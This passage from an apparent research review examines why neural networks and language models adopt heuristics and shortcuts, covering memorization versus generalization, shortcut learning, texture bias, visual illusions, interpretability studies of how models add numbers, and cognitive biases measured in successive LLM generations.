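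Suppose there are only two colours, and the two training urns are 80% red and 20% red. A new urn is 60% red, and 60 of the first 100 balls drawn from it are red. The memorizing strategy assigns almost all probability to the 80% urn, so it gives red a probability of 0.80. The generalizing strategy gives (60 + 1)/(100 + 2), or 0.598, which is close to the true 0.60. On the two training urns, however, memorizing is better because it needs fewer draws to settle on the right mix. The generalizing strategy is a heuristic because it ignores which urns appeared in training.

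The networks behaved like the memorizing strategy when there were few urns and like the generalizing one when there were many. With an intermediate number, they generalized early in training and memorized later. The same pattern appeared in a classification task and a regression task, where the generalizing strategy is ridge regression. It is puzzling that the networks generalized at all, because memorizing gave better predictions on the training data.

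Wurgaft and colleagues explain the pattern as a trade-off:

log odds of memorizing = γ × N^(1−α) × ΔL − ΔC

N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is the difference in average training loss, which is positive when memorizing predicts better. ΔC is how much more heavily the network's bias toward simplicity penalizes memorizing. The constants γ and α, fitted to the networks' behaviour, set how quickly evidence builds up. When the log odds are 0, the predicted output is an even mix of the two strategies, and when they are 2, memorizing gets about 88% of the weight.

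To estimate ΔC, the researchers compressed the code and data each strategy needs, raised each file size to a fitted power, and compared the results. The memorizing strategy needs a description of every training urn, so its file grows with the number of urns.

Early in training, N is small and ΔC determines the outcome, so the network generalizes. As N grows, the memorizing strategy's better predictions count for more, and the network eventually switches to it. If α is 0.5, for example, evidence grows with the square root of N, so doubling ΔC while ΔL stays the same means the network takes four times as long to switch.

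With only three fitted quantities per setting, the model closely reproduced the networks' predictions, including under conditions left out of the fitting. Across 72 sets of conditions, it explained an average of 97% of the variance in the regression task. Agreement averaged 92% in classification, and the rank correlation with the urn networks' predictions averaged 0.97. The model also correctly predicted that the time before a network switches to memorizing grows more than proportionally with the number of urns, although the last two switches measured deviated from the predicted curve.

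The study by Wurgaft and colleagues is weaker evidence for a limit than the experiment by Binz and colleagues, who set the limit themselves. Wurgaft and colleagues controlled the environment through the number of urns, but they inferred the complexity penalty, which predicts very well. They acknowledge that file size is a crude stand-in for how hard a strategy is for a transformer to implement. They also modelled the networks only on sequences from the training tasks, and each task had only two main strategies.

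Their result also qualifies the earlier point that pretraining does not penalize a network for using its capacity. The preference for simplicity acted like such a penalty, although it was not applied at each use, and further training gradually outweighed it. A large model could therefore use a simple rule because it has not yet seen enough data of some kind to make a more complicated one worthwhile.

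### Learning arithmetic and predicting gambles

A language model that makes human-like choices between gambles may have learned them from text by people who gamble. In *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024) sought to rule this out by training a transformer with eight layers and about 10 million weights only on arithmetic. Its million training equations had the form 0.5 × 100 = 50, usually with two such products added or subtracted. Comparing two gambles by their expected value requires the same calculations.

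Zhu and colleagues controlled the environment by choosing which numbers appeared. In the realistic version, probabilities near 0 and 1 were common, as they are in the phrases English speakers use for probability, and small amounts of money were far more common than large ones, as in bank records. The control version drew all numbers evenly from the same ranges. The researchers also made a copy of each version with the signs of the answers scrambled.

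Zhu and colleagues gave the network the sums for each pair of gambles and extracted its internal representations. They then fitted a regression that used these representations to predict how often people chose each gamble. The network itself never chose between gambles, and human data were used to fit the regression but not to train the network. The table shows the percentage of variance in people's choices that each method explained on problems not used in the fitting. The larger dataset has about 13,000 choice problems and the smaller one 270, before exclusions.

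| Source of the prediction | Larger dataset | Smaller dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Correct sums, realistic numbers | 57.7% | 51.7% |
| Correct sums, evenly spread numbers | 56.4% | 46.3% |
| Scrambled signs, realistic numbers | 38.5% | 33.6% |
| Same network, untrained | 33.1% | 23.5% |
| Llama 3, with 70 billion weights, reading the problems as text | 54.0% | 35.0% |
| Network trained directly on human choices | 62.3% | 50.3% |

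Most of the gain came from learning correct arithmetic. Scrambling the signs lowered the figure for the larger dataset by 19 percentage points, while replacing realistic numbers with evenly spread ones lowered it by only 1.3. The second drop is larger in the smaller dataset, but the standard errors there are 3 to 5 points. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the human experiments may have covered too narrow a range of numbers to show a bigger effect.

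The network's internal representations give somewhat better evidence that realistic numbers matter. Zhu and colleagues reduced its representations of probabilities and amounts to one curve each and compared the curves with prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people distort probabilities and weigh losses more heavily than gains. Training on realistic numbers produced curves with the general shape that prospect theory describes, while other training produced fewer of these distortions. The probability curve's parameter was 0.58, close to the 0.61 that Tversky and Kahneman estimated for gains, but the loss-aversion parameter was 1.4, well below the value of about 2.25 in people.

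The paper also reports that the network predicts human choices better than prospect theory does. This claim is well supported for the larger dataset, where prospect theory explained 51.5% of the variance even in the data used to fit it. In the smaller dataset, prospect theory explained 54.2%, slightly more than the network explained on held-out problems, so the results are too close to show which predicts better.

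This experiment isolates the effect of the environment and shows that a network that has never read human text can represent gambles in a way that helps predict human choices. It provides much less evidence about the effect of limits. When Zhu and colleagues shrank the network to about 30,000 weights, the figure for the larger dataset fell from 57.7% to 30.6%. The tighter limit on capacity therefore made the network worse at predicting human choices, perhaps because it could no longer do the arithmetic well enough.

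### From a small network to a large one

A small network shows that certain conditions are enough to produce a strategy, but a large language model may use the same strategy for another reason. The arithmetic network needed no human text to represent gambles in a human-like way. Llama 3 was trained on a great deal of human text, so any human-like tendencies it has could still come from copying.

Binz and colleagues trained a network that used all its bits for one kind of task, and they increased β until the limit affected its strategy. A language model's weights also have limited capacity, but many skills must share it, and outsiders can't easily measure whether the limit affects any one of them.

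Wurgaft and colleagues found that wider networks memorized more and that the fitted complexity penalty fell roughly exponentially with width. If that trend continued, the penalty would be small for a very large model. But such a model is also trained on far more tasks, which makes memorizing them all more complex. These effects oppose each other, and we can't use the equation to tell which is stronger until someone estimates ΔL and ΔC for a real language model. A real model also has many more than two strategies available.

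A large model's environment is also less definite. Binz and colleagues trained a separate network for each environment, so a network in the ordered-cue environment never had to infer that the cues were in order. A language model uses one set of weights for every situation and must infer from the prompt which situation it is in. It might have learned both heuristics but apply the wrong one because the prompt resembles text where that heuristic was useful.

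A language model can contain information that predicts human choices without making similar choices itself. A regression on Llama 3's internal representations of the text problems explained 66.2% of the variance in human choices in the larger dataset, measured on the data used for fitting. When Zhu and colleagues instead asked Llama 3 to pick a gamble, the probabilities it gave to each option explained only 14.2%. Ku and colleagues report that language models choose gambles almost entirely by expected value when they write out their reasoning, but make noisier choices, sometimes ignoring the gambles' probabilities, when they don't.

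### Storage is not thinking time

Binz and colleagues limited the number of bits used to store a procedure, whereas the calculations about anchoring and sampling included a penalty for the time taken to run one. These constraints can favour opposite strategies. For example, memorizing a multiplication table up to 12 × 12 means storing 144 products but gives any of them at once, so a heavy penalty on time favours it. Multiplying by repeated addition requires storing only one short rule but may take eleven additions for a single answer, so it is better when storage is heavily penalized.

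Even when Binz and colleagues' network uses one cue, it produces four weights and multiplies each by a cue difference, with three of the products close to zero. The one-cue heuristic shortens the description of the network but does not reduce the number of steps in its standard calculation. A person using one cue does save time, because they can skip reading the other three.

In people, the two kinds of saving seem to go together. In the first two experiments, participants whose choices fitted a higher β also tended to answer faster, with rank correlations of −0.42 and −0.36 between β and response time. This makes it harder to tell from people's choices alone which limit produced them. Binz and colleagues note that Lieder and colleagues had already derived take-the-best from a limit on time, so the two limits can lead to nearly the same one-cue rule.

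Equal weighting better distinguishes a limit on reading cues from a limit on storage. It has a short description, because every cue gets the same weight, but it requires reading all the cues. An agent penalized for each cue it reads should therefore use fewer cues as the penalty rises, even when high values are always good. An agent penalized only for storage should keep using all four. Binz and colleagues observe that theories that build strategies from individual computations easily produce one-cue rules but have trouble producing equal weighting, as one would expect from this difference.

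In a language model, storage corresponds to the weights and thinking time mostly to reasoning tokens. We therefore can't predict the effect of a penalty on reasoning tokens from a result about a penalty on weights. But the two resources can partly replace each other. A model with no room in its weights for a multiplication table can calculate products in its reasoning tokens, so a shortcut that first arose to save storage may still disappear when the model has more time to think.

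## Checking for shortcuts that training makes cheap to learn

A network may use a rule because it was easy to learn, even if a better rule would run just as fast. Training has to find a procedure before storage or thinking time can limit its use, and some procedures take far more data and more adjustment of the weights to find than others.

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) call such rules shortcuts. A shortcut works on data like the training data but fails when conditions change. In a small demonstration, they trained a three-layer network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars appeared only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures arranged the same way, but no better than guessing when position no longer indicated the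 shape.

The network could have classified the training pictures correctly by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It does the same multiplications and additions whichever rule it uses, so saving computation can't explain why it used position.

The same thing happens with medical data. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognize the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had more cases than others. In the training hospitals, the token was a valid cue in the sense that take-the-best uses. By the standard of ecological rationality, the network fitted that environment well, but its developers wanted it to work in other hospitals too.

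Geirhos and colleagues trace shortcuts to four things that together determine which solutions a network finds easily: its architecture, its training data, the penalty that training minimizes, and the algorithm that adjusts the weights. A convolutional network could not have learned the position shortcut, because it applies the same small detectors all over a picture. More data of the same kind rarely helps, because the new examples contain the same coincidence.

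### Why the easier feature wins

Gradient descent, the usual algorithm for adjusting weights, changes each weight in proportion to how much a small change would reduce the error. Suppose a network predicts a label by multiplying two features by separate weights and adding the results, and one feature's values are eight times as large as the other's. A given change in that feature's weight moves the output eight times as far, and gradient descent also makes the change eight times as large, so the feature's contribution to the output grows 64 times as fast. By the time the smaller feature affects the output noticeably, the network already predicts most of the labels from the larger one, and little error remains to drive further learning.

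Animals show a related effect that psychologists call blocking. Once an animal has learned that a flash of light predicts food, it sometimes fails to learn that a new signal predicts food just as reliably.

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separately varied a feature's predictivity, which is how often it indicates the right label, and its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. They generated examples from a "core" feature and a potential shortcut, and multiplied the shortcut by a constant to make it more available. They then mixed the two into a list of 100 numbers, which was the only input the networks received.

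The core feature predicted the right label 90% of the time. When the shortcut was just as predictive, networks preferred it because it was more available. When the shortcut was right only 85% of the time but was 64 times as large, they still relied on it too much. An ideal classifier would also use both features, but it would weight the core feature about two and a half times as heavily as the shortcut. Hermann and colleagues score a network from −1 to 1 by how much more it relies on the shortcut than the ideal classifier does. One of their example networks scored 0.53.

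Deeper networks had a larger bias. This helps to distinguish a shortcut that training makes easy to learn from one caused by too few serial steps, which should shrink in a deeper network. Purely linear networks, which can only add and scale their inputs, were nearly unbiased, and a single nonlinear hidden layer was enough to produce the bias. In a linear network, the head start in the two-weight example is temporary because training eventually approaches the one set of weights that fits best. In nonlinear networks, the preference remained after training. Hermann and colleagues also derive this difference mathematically for very wide two-layer networks, using some approximations.

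They then repeated the test with pictures of a circle and a square, using the colour of each shape as one of the two features. ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, favoured the circle's colour when the circle covered more pixels, even when the square's colour was the better predictor.

Outside such experiments, a shortcut's availability may be harder to separate from how often it agrees with the correct label. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) estimates availability from a network's behaviour in training and finds that the estimate rises with this agreement.

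### Texture and shape

The best-known shortcut in image recognition is texture. In experiments published in 2019, Robert Geirhos and others showed people and networks pictures in which two cues disagreed, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) gives the usual score, which counts only the answers that match one of the cues:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

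People scored about 0.96. ResNet-50, a larger version of ResNet-18 trained on about 1.3 million labelled photographs, scored about 0.22. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) likewise reports that standard networks of this kind classify by texture on 70–80% of trials.

These results fit the finding about the circle and the square, because texture often covers much of a picture while an outline takes up few pixels. Hermann and colleagues also describe a study in which networks classified more by shape as the researchers made the background texture fainter.

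A network's preference for texture over shape depends heavily on its training pictures. Geirhos and his co-workers retrained ResNet-50 on photographs repainted in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which made texture useless as a cue. Its shape-bias score rose to 0.81, with no increase in computation per picture. Network size may also matter. In 2023 Google reported a score of 0.87 for ViT-22B, a vision network with 22 billion weights.

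Other changes to training have also shifted networks' preference towards shape. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) trains networks on pictures that go from blurred and faint to sharp, as a child's sight does. Blur removes fine texture and leaves outlines, so shape is the easier cue early in training. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), ordinary vision networks relied mainly on texture, while networks whose training also used language moved markedly towards shape. Both results suggest that people's preference for shape could come partly from the order and kind of their experience, although neither experiment was on people.

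The score leaves out answers that match neither cue, so it can be higher for a network that recognizes fewer shapes. A network that gives 20 shape answers, 5 texture answers and 75 wrong ones scores 0.80, while one that gives 60 shape answers, 20 texture answers and 20 wrong ones scores 0.75. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* also shows that the "texture" in some test pictures contains traces of the original object's outline. In *Visual Anagrams*, removing the texture from the background raised ordinary networks' scores as much as training on repainted pictures does. A higher score may therefore mean that a network has become better at ignoring the background without representing shape any better.

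### Illusions that networks share, and some they don't

Illusions offer a closer comparison with human perception, because people and networks can make the same mistake. In 2018 Eiji Watanabe and colleagues reported that a network trained only to predict the next frames of a video also predicted rotation in a still picture that appears to people to rotate. The network had never processed any text, so it could not have learned the illusion from descriptions. A better candidate explanation is that people and the network share the task of predicting what comes next.

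Vision-language models, which take in pictures and answer in words, are harder to interpret because their training text discusses famous illusions at length. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) presents a test based on 27 classic illusions that lets researchers change the picture and the wording of the question independently. *Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding* (2026) summarizes the main result: when the researchers altered a picture so that the sizes really differed, the models kept their original answer. A person would notice a large enough difference. The models seem to have learned the shortcut of recognizing a famous picture and repeating the answer that goes with it.

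The same work describes a competition entry that reduced the problem without further training. The entry preprocessed the pictures, changed the prompt and took the majority of five answers from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It reached 90.48% accuracy on 630 pictures and 98.41% on a subset that people had checked. With these steps, the model could evidently answer from the picture.

The Watanabe illusion gives a different result. People who extend a line in their minds pick a target that the line would miss. *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion* (2026) finds that models encode the line's true direction accurately but report the same wrong target as people, so inaccurate perception of the line is not the cause. The bias appears in the late layers that process language, and changing the prompt does not remove it. Extending a line takes further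 computation after its direction is known, so a limit in the later layers could cause the bias. Habits learned from human text could also cause it.

### Adding without carrying

Shortcuts in reasoning are harder to observe, but researchers can look for them inside a language model. Arithmetic suits this work because the right answer and the method taught in school are both known.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) tested four language models straight after pretraining on problems such as "226 − 68 =". They replaced parts of a model's internal activity with activity from a different problem and measured how much each replacement changed the answer. A few attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, brought the two numbers to the final position. Neurons in the middle and later layers then produced the result.

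In the version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for accurate arithmetic. Many responded to a simple pattern. For example, one was most active when the answer to a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and it made numbers in that range more likely as the model's output. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the most important neurons to rules of this kind, and called the collection a "bag of heuristics".

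A few such rules can determine an answer that none of them could determine alone. Suppose one neuron favours results from 150 to 180, another favours results ending in 8, and a third favours results from 140 to 165. Only 158 gets support from all three. Consistent with this, removing the neurons for one type of rule lowered accuracy, which was initially 95%, by an average of 29 percentage points on problems where the rule applied, and by less on other problems.

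Nikankin and colleagues also examined saved copies of Pythia, another model, from different points in its training. The rules built up gradually and showed no sign of having replaced an earlier method. One plausible reason is that each narrow rule improves predictions a little as soon as the network has learned it, while a carrying procedure is of little use until all its parts work together. Training can therefore add the rules one at a time, even though they save no computation when the model runs.

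Researchers at Anthropic found that their model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers in a more organized way. For 36 + 59, one path through the network estimated that the sum was near 92, while another used the final digits, 6 and 9, to look up the sum's last digit, 5. The table compares this with the method taught in school.

| Step | Carrying | Parallel paths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 + 9 = 15, so write 5 and carry 1 | The sum is near 92; at the same time, its last digit is 5 |
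| 2 | 3 + 5 + 1 = 9, so write 9 | The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95 |

The rough estimate only has to be within five of the true sum. If the true sum is 95, an estimate of 89 is too far off, because it is closer to 85. Someone who forgets to carry the 1 also gets 85, so we can't tell from a single wrong answer which method produced it. But forgetting a carry always makes the sum too small, whereas a rough estimate can be too high or too low.

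For two-digit numbers, both methods take two steps. For ten-digit numbers, carrying takes up to ten, since each column may depend on a carry from the one to its right. A transformer can do many calculations at once but has a fixed number of layers, so a method that works on several parts of the sum in parallel suits it better. People can take more steps but can do little at once, so carrying suits them because they can work on one column at a time and leave the rest on paper.

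When the Anthropic researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described carrying the 1. Its training text contains many such explanations, and learning to repeat them is a different task from learning to add. The tracing also has limits. *Circuit Tracing* explains that the method follows the steps of a "replacement model", which swaps part of the original network for a more readable part trained to imitate it.

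Other experiments support the view that networks process the columns in parallel. If a network carried from right to left, the carry from the units column should be detectable in earlier layers than the carry from the tens. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) found that in three-digit sums, carries in every column began to be detectable around layer 14 and were almost perfectly detectable by layer 19.

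In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) found largely separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds digits. While a model worked on 347 + 231, they replaced the activity of its units group with activity from 261 + 512. They predicted that the model would answer 573, which is the correct answer, 578, with the last digit changed to match the other sum, 773. In a version of this test on the hundreds digit, the swap raised the probability of the predicted answer from 0.23% to 45.79%. Swaps did not always change the model's most likely answer, and the main tests used sums without carries, where each digit can be computed independently anyway.

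Baeumel and colleagues take their results as evidence that language models do more than apply heuristics. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, go further and propose a single algorithm. They found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, and argue that the models add by rotating it, much as one adds hours on a clock. On a dial with ten positions, moving 9 steps from 6 ends at 5, the last digit of 6 + 9.

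These accounts need not all conflict, since the studies used different models and described them at different levels of detail. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026), which explains how models compare measurements by combining simple cues, cautions that its methods do not uniquely identify the model's mechanism, and the same caution applies here. A researcher who looks for rules that people find meaningful will tend to find some, as Nikankin and colleagues admit about their own categories. The evidence that the models' computations run in parallel is stronger than the evidence for any one description of those computations.

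### Rounding a carry

Longer sums show where these methods fail. Most language models write an answer from left to right, so they need the carry into the first digit before they have written any of the others. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) describes a rule that checks only the next column. For 147 + 293, the hundreds add up to 3 and the tens to 13, so there must be a carry and the first digit is 4. For 147 + 255, the tens add up to 9. Whether they produce a carry depends on the units, which the rule doesn't check, so a model using it has to guess between 3 and 4.

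Two random digits add up to 9 one time in ten, which leaves the carry in doubt, so the rule would get about 95% of such digits right. A test of random sums would barely reveal the rule, but its accuracy would fall to 50% on a test in which the tens always add up to 9. With three numbers to add, the next column leaves the carry in doubt twice as often, one time in five.

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, found a finer version of the same weakness in Qwen3-4B, a small Chinese language model, when it added three ten-digit numbers. The network seems to hold an estimate of everything that the columns to the right contribute. If the next two columns add up to 14 and 11, the contribution is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, and rounding down gives a carry of 1. Wen and colleagues assume that the estimate contains random noise and write the chance of a wrong carry as

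P(error) = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ)

Here δ is the part of the contribution after the decimal point, σ is the size of the noise, and Q(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds x. The best fit gave σ ≈ 0.05. With that much noise, a contribution of 0.98 leads to a wrong carry about 34% of the time, and a contribution of 0.5 almost never does. The observed errors followed this pattern fairly well (R² = 0.80), with peaks where the contribution was near a whole number.

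When the researchers decoded the network's internal activity, the carries also caused more errors than the column sums. Combining the decoded column sums with the true carries gave 96.0% of digits correctly, but combining the decoded carries with the true column sums gave only 90.5%.

Limited depth doesn't make these errors inevitable. Adding a list of numbers is in TC⁰, as counting is, so some transformer of fixed depth could in principle find every carry in one pass. Training instead produced an estimate that is good enough for most sums.

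### What the analyst should add

An ordinary test set can't expose a shortcut because the cue and the target agree there, as they did in training, so the researcher has to build a test in which they disagree. Geirhos and colleagues say such a test should differ clearly from the training data, have a well-defined right answer, and be difficult for current models. Addition problems in which the tens column adds up to 9 meet the first two conditions and take almost no effort to write, and anyone can check whether they are still difficult for a new model.

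Geirhos and colleagues advise against crediting a network with a higher ability when a shortcut adequately explains its success. They borrow this warning from animal psychology, where rats that seemed to tell subtle colours apart in a maze were smelling the paint. The apparent ability disappeared once the experimenters controlled for the smell.

A resource-rational analyst has a further use for such results. Equation 3 charges a heuristic for the time and capacity it uses while running. For a network, the analyst should also charge it for learning:

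value of h = expected benefit − running cost per use − learning cost / number of uses

Suppose a texture rule is right 90% of the time after 1,000 training steps, and a shape rule is right 95% of the time after 100,000. Both run in one forward pass, so they use the same compute once trained. If training stops at 10,000 steps, the network will probably use texture, even though shape would be more accurate. Whether the longer training would have been worth the extra compute depends on how often people will use the network.

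The developer sets the training budget, and gradient descent learns whatever is easiest to learn within it. Nothing in this process balances the time a procedure takes to learn against its later use. The set H then becomes a range from procedures that are quick to learn to those that are slow, rather than a boundary between possible and impossible ones. A longer budget does not always help, as the lasting bias in the nonlinear networks showed.

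Learning a procedure takes effort for people too, but teaching can reduce that effort. A child who is shown how to carry does not have to work it out from many finished sums. A language model's training text also explains carrying, but the 36 + 59 example suggests that these explanations shaped how the model describes addition more than how its layers compute it.

An analyst can estimate how hard each cue is to learn by training copies of a small network, each on data where only one cue is predictive, and counting the examples each copy needs. If the full network relies on the quicker cue even where the slower one predicts better, and still does so when made deeper, ease of learning is a better explanation than the computation needed to use the slower cue.

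## Separating imitation, architecture and cost in language models

A human-like bias in a large language model could come from its training text, its architecture, or a limit on how much computation it can do. To separate these causes, researchers first need to know which biases the models have, and these have changed from one generation of models to the next.

### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

In 2022 Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz tested OpenAI's GPT-3 on classic problems from the psychology of judgment. *Humanlike Cognitive Patterns as Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models*, a review by Tang and Kejriwal (2024), reports that GPT-3 showed three of the six human biases on one list. One was the framing effect, in which a choice depends on whether the same outcomes are described as gains or losses. GPT-3 also answered some famous problems roughly correctly, but did much worse after minor changes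 to the wording. Its training data probably included the original problems.

In *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*, Hagendorff and Fabi (2023) tested language models with the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions invite a quick wrong answer. In the best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. GPT-3 made human-like mistakes on such questions, while ChatGPT and GPT-4 mostly avoided them.

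In *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?*, Suri, Slater and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, for anchoring. They asked it to think of a random number, judge whether John, a bartender in Memphis, owned more or fewer books than that number, and estimate how many he owned. They ran 60 separate chats and put the same questions to 60 people.

| Range of the random number | ChatGPT's mean estimate | People's mean estimate |
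|---|---|---|
| 10 to 20 | 20.8 | 22.5 |
| 100 to 200 | 106.0 | 80.5 |

Ten trials with GPT-4 gave similar averages, 22 and 94. Suri and colleagues argue that a language model has no emotions and no wish to save effort, so patterns in language may be enough to produce such effects and may partly explain them in people. The argument holds only if nothing else about GPT-3.5 could have produced the effect, but the model had computational limits of its own.

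Language models also had trouble with a famous question about a woman called Linda. People tend to judge it more likely that Linda is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller, which is impossible. ChatGPT consistently made the same mistake until one of the researchers described it on social media. The next day it answered correctly, perhaps because of training on human feedback, and the team had to write a new problem. A correct answer to a well-known test may therefore be weak evidence of how a model handles an unfamiliar one.

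Progress between model generations was also uneven. Tang and Kejriwal describe a study in which GPT-4 was more accurate than GPT-3.5 on management problems but more biased in several contexts. In the widest survey of the period, *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues ran 30,000 tests of 30 biases on 20 models and found each bias in at least some of the models.

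### Models of 2025 and 2026

Anchoring is still common. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) measured how an anchor shifted the probabilities that six open models assigned to possible answers. The shifts were mostly toward the anchor, but their size varied a lot between models.

*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) compares anchoring with five other biases in seven models, including GPT-5.1, DeepSeek's R1 and versions of Claude Haiku 4.5. Each test comes from the set by Malberg and colleagues and has a neutral version and one with the feature that biases people, such as an irrelevant number. The score is the difference between the average answers to the two versions, divided by the length of the answer scale, and is positive when answers shift in the direction typical of people.

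| Bias | Average score | Models that lean the human way |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.16 | 7 of 7 |
| Availability | −0.04 | 1 of 7 |
| Escalation of commitment (continuing a failing project because of past investment) | −0.07 | 0 of 7 |
| Confirmation (favouring information that agrees with one's view) | −0.14 | 0 of 7 |
| Framing | −0.34 | 0 of 7 |
| Loss aversion (weighing losses more than equal gains) | −0.59 | 0 of 7 |

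On an 11-option scale, a score of 0.16 is a shift of about one and a half options. The battery had just five items per bias, and only the anchoring and framing results were statistically reliable across items. On loss aversion, the size of the models' lean varied from item to item, although all seven models leaned the same way on average.

Kraishan suggests that training on people's preferences may have pushed models past neutral, so that they now err in the opposite direction from people. An agent that maximizes expected value would also produce the loss-aversion result. Malberg and colleagues, by contrast, found that their models mostly showed biases in the human direction. Kraishan used newer models, averaged ten answers per question and sampled only a few items, and can't say which of these differences matters.

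All seven models are transformers trained on a great deal of human text. If they simply reproduced people's choices, all six biases should go in the same direction as people's. An account of anchoring therefore has to explain why it persisted when the other five biases did not.

### What each cause predicts

The most direct way to test a cause is to change it and hold the others fixed. The table gives predictions for four causes. "Budget" means the number of reasoning tokens or samples a model can use before it answers.

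| Cause of the bias | New training text | New architecture | Larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation: the model copies people's biased judgments | Weakens without those judgments; reverses if the text shows the opposite bias | Stays, if the new network learns the text equally well | Changes little |
| Environment: the habit was useful for the problems in the text | Weakens only if the problems change, for example if numbers in questions stop being informative | Stays, if the new network learns the text equally well | Changes little, unless extra thought reveals that this problem is unusual |
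| Architecture: the design restricts how information moves | Stays | Weakens or disappears once the restriction is gone | Changes little, unless reasoning tokens offer a way around the restriction |
| Cost: a better answer needs more computation than the agent spends | Stays, if the problems are the same | Changes only if the new design alters how much one pass can compute | Weakens |

Architecture and cost overlap because the number of layers is part of a network's design and also limits how many steps it can compute in sequence. I count this limit under cost and use "architecture" to mean the routes information can take, such as which tokens can draw on which others.

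Imitation and environment are also hard to tell apart, since both depend on the training text. Removing every biased judgment from that text and changing nothing else would separate them, but nobody knows how to do this for a large model. Causes can also combine. For example, a model might copy anchoring from people and lack the computation to correct it.

### Exchanging the instruction data

Earlier work had found that fine-tuning a model on instruction data (requests paired with good answers) often increased its biases. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) asked whether fine-tuning created these biases or brought out something pretraining had left in the weights.

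They used two open models whose instruction data are public, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. OLMo's developers had fine-tuned it on Tulu-2, a collection of conversations, and T5's had used Flan, a collection of more than a thousand language tasks. The researchers fine-tuned both models on both collections, running each of the four combinations three times with different random seeds. The seed changes the starting values of the newly trained weights and the order of the examples. To save computing time, they trained a small set of added weights and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000.

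Itzhak and colleagues then scored each of the twelve models on 32 biases, 30 of them from Malberg's set, and treated the scores as a position in a 32-dimensional space, where models with similar biases lie close together. The average distance between models was 1.18 when they shared a pretrained base and 1.33 when they didn't. It was 1.24 when they shared instruction data and 1.28 when they didn't. On a standard measure of how well a grouping fits, where 0 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation, grouping by pretraining scored 0.104, by instruction data 0.028 and at random 0.014.

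The models therefore resembled their pretrained base more than their instruction data, but 0.104 is still close to zero. The base explains a modest part of the differences between models, and only some biases followed it when averaged over three seeds.

| Bias | OLMo + Tulu-2 | OLMo + Flan | T5 + Tulu-2 | T5 + Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Anchoring | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
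| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |

Framing and anchoring depend on the pretrained model, while loss aversion depends on the instruction data. Three seeds are too few for firm conclusions about any single bias. For example, the T5 models trained on Tulu-2 scored 0.28, 0.29 and −0.01 on anchoring, and those trained on Flan ranged from −0.08 to 0.67 on in-group bias.

The experiment traces much of the overall pattern to pretraining, but "pretraining" here covers every difference between the two base models. OLMo and T5 learned from different text and differ in size, training goal and architecture. OLMo processes text from left to right, so each token draws only on earlier ones. T5 has an encoder that processes the whole question in both directions before a decoder writes the answer. A bias that follows the base model could come from any of these differences.

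Itzhak and colleagues repeated the analysis on six models that other groups had built from Llama 2 and Mistral, and these also grouped by base model. Llama 2 and Mistral are much more alike in design than OLMo and T5 are, so differences in pretraining text are a more likely explanation for this grouping. But their developers did not publish that text, so outsiders cannot check what it contained.

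Researchers could cleanly test imitation by pretraining one network design on two bodies of text, and architecture by pretraining two designs on the same text. Itzhak and colleagues considered the imitation test but rejected it as too expensive. Zhu and colleagues did a small version of it when they trained an arithmetic network on realistic numbers and on evenly spread ones.

### Copying preferences for invented money

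In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) tested directly for copying by giving models reports of human behaviour and checking whether the models followed it. They ran the test on GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, an open Chinese model, using two invented currencies, the Tenit and the Tana, which exchange one for one.

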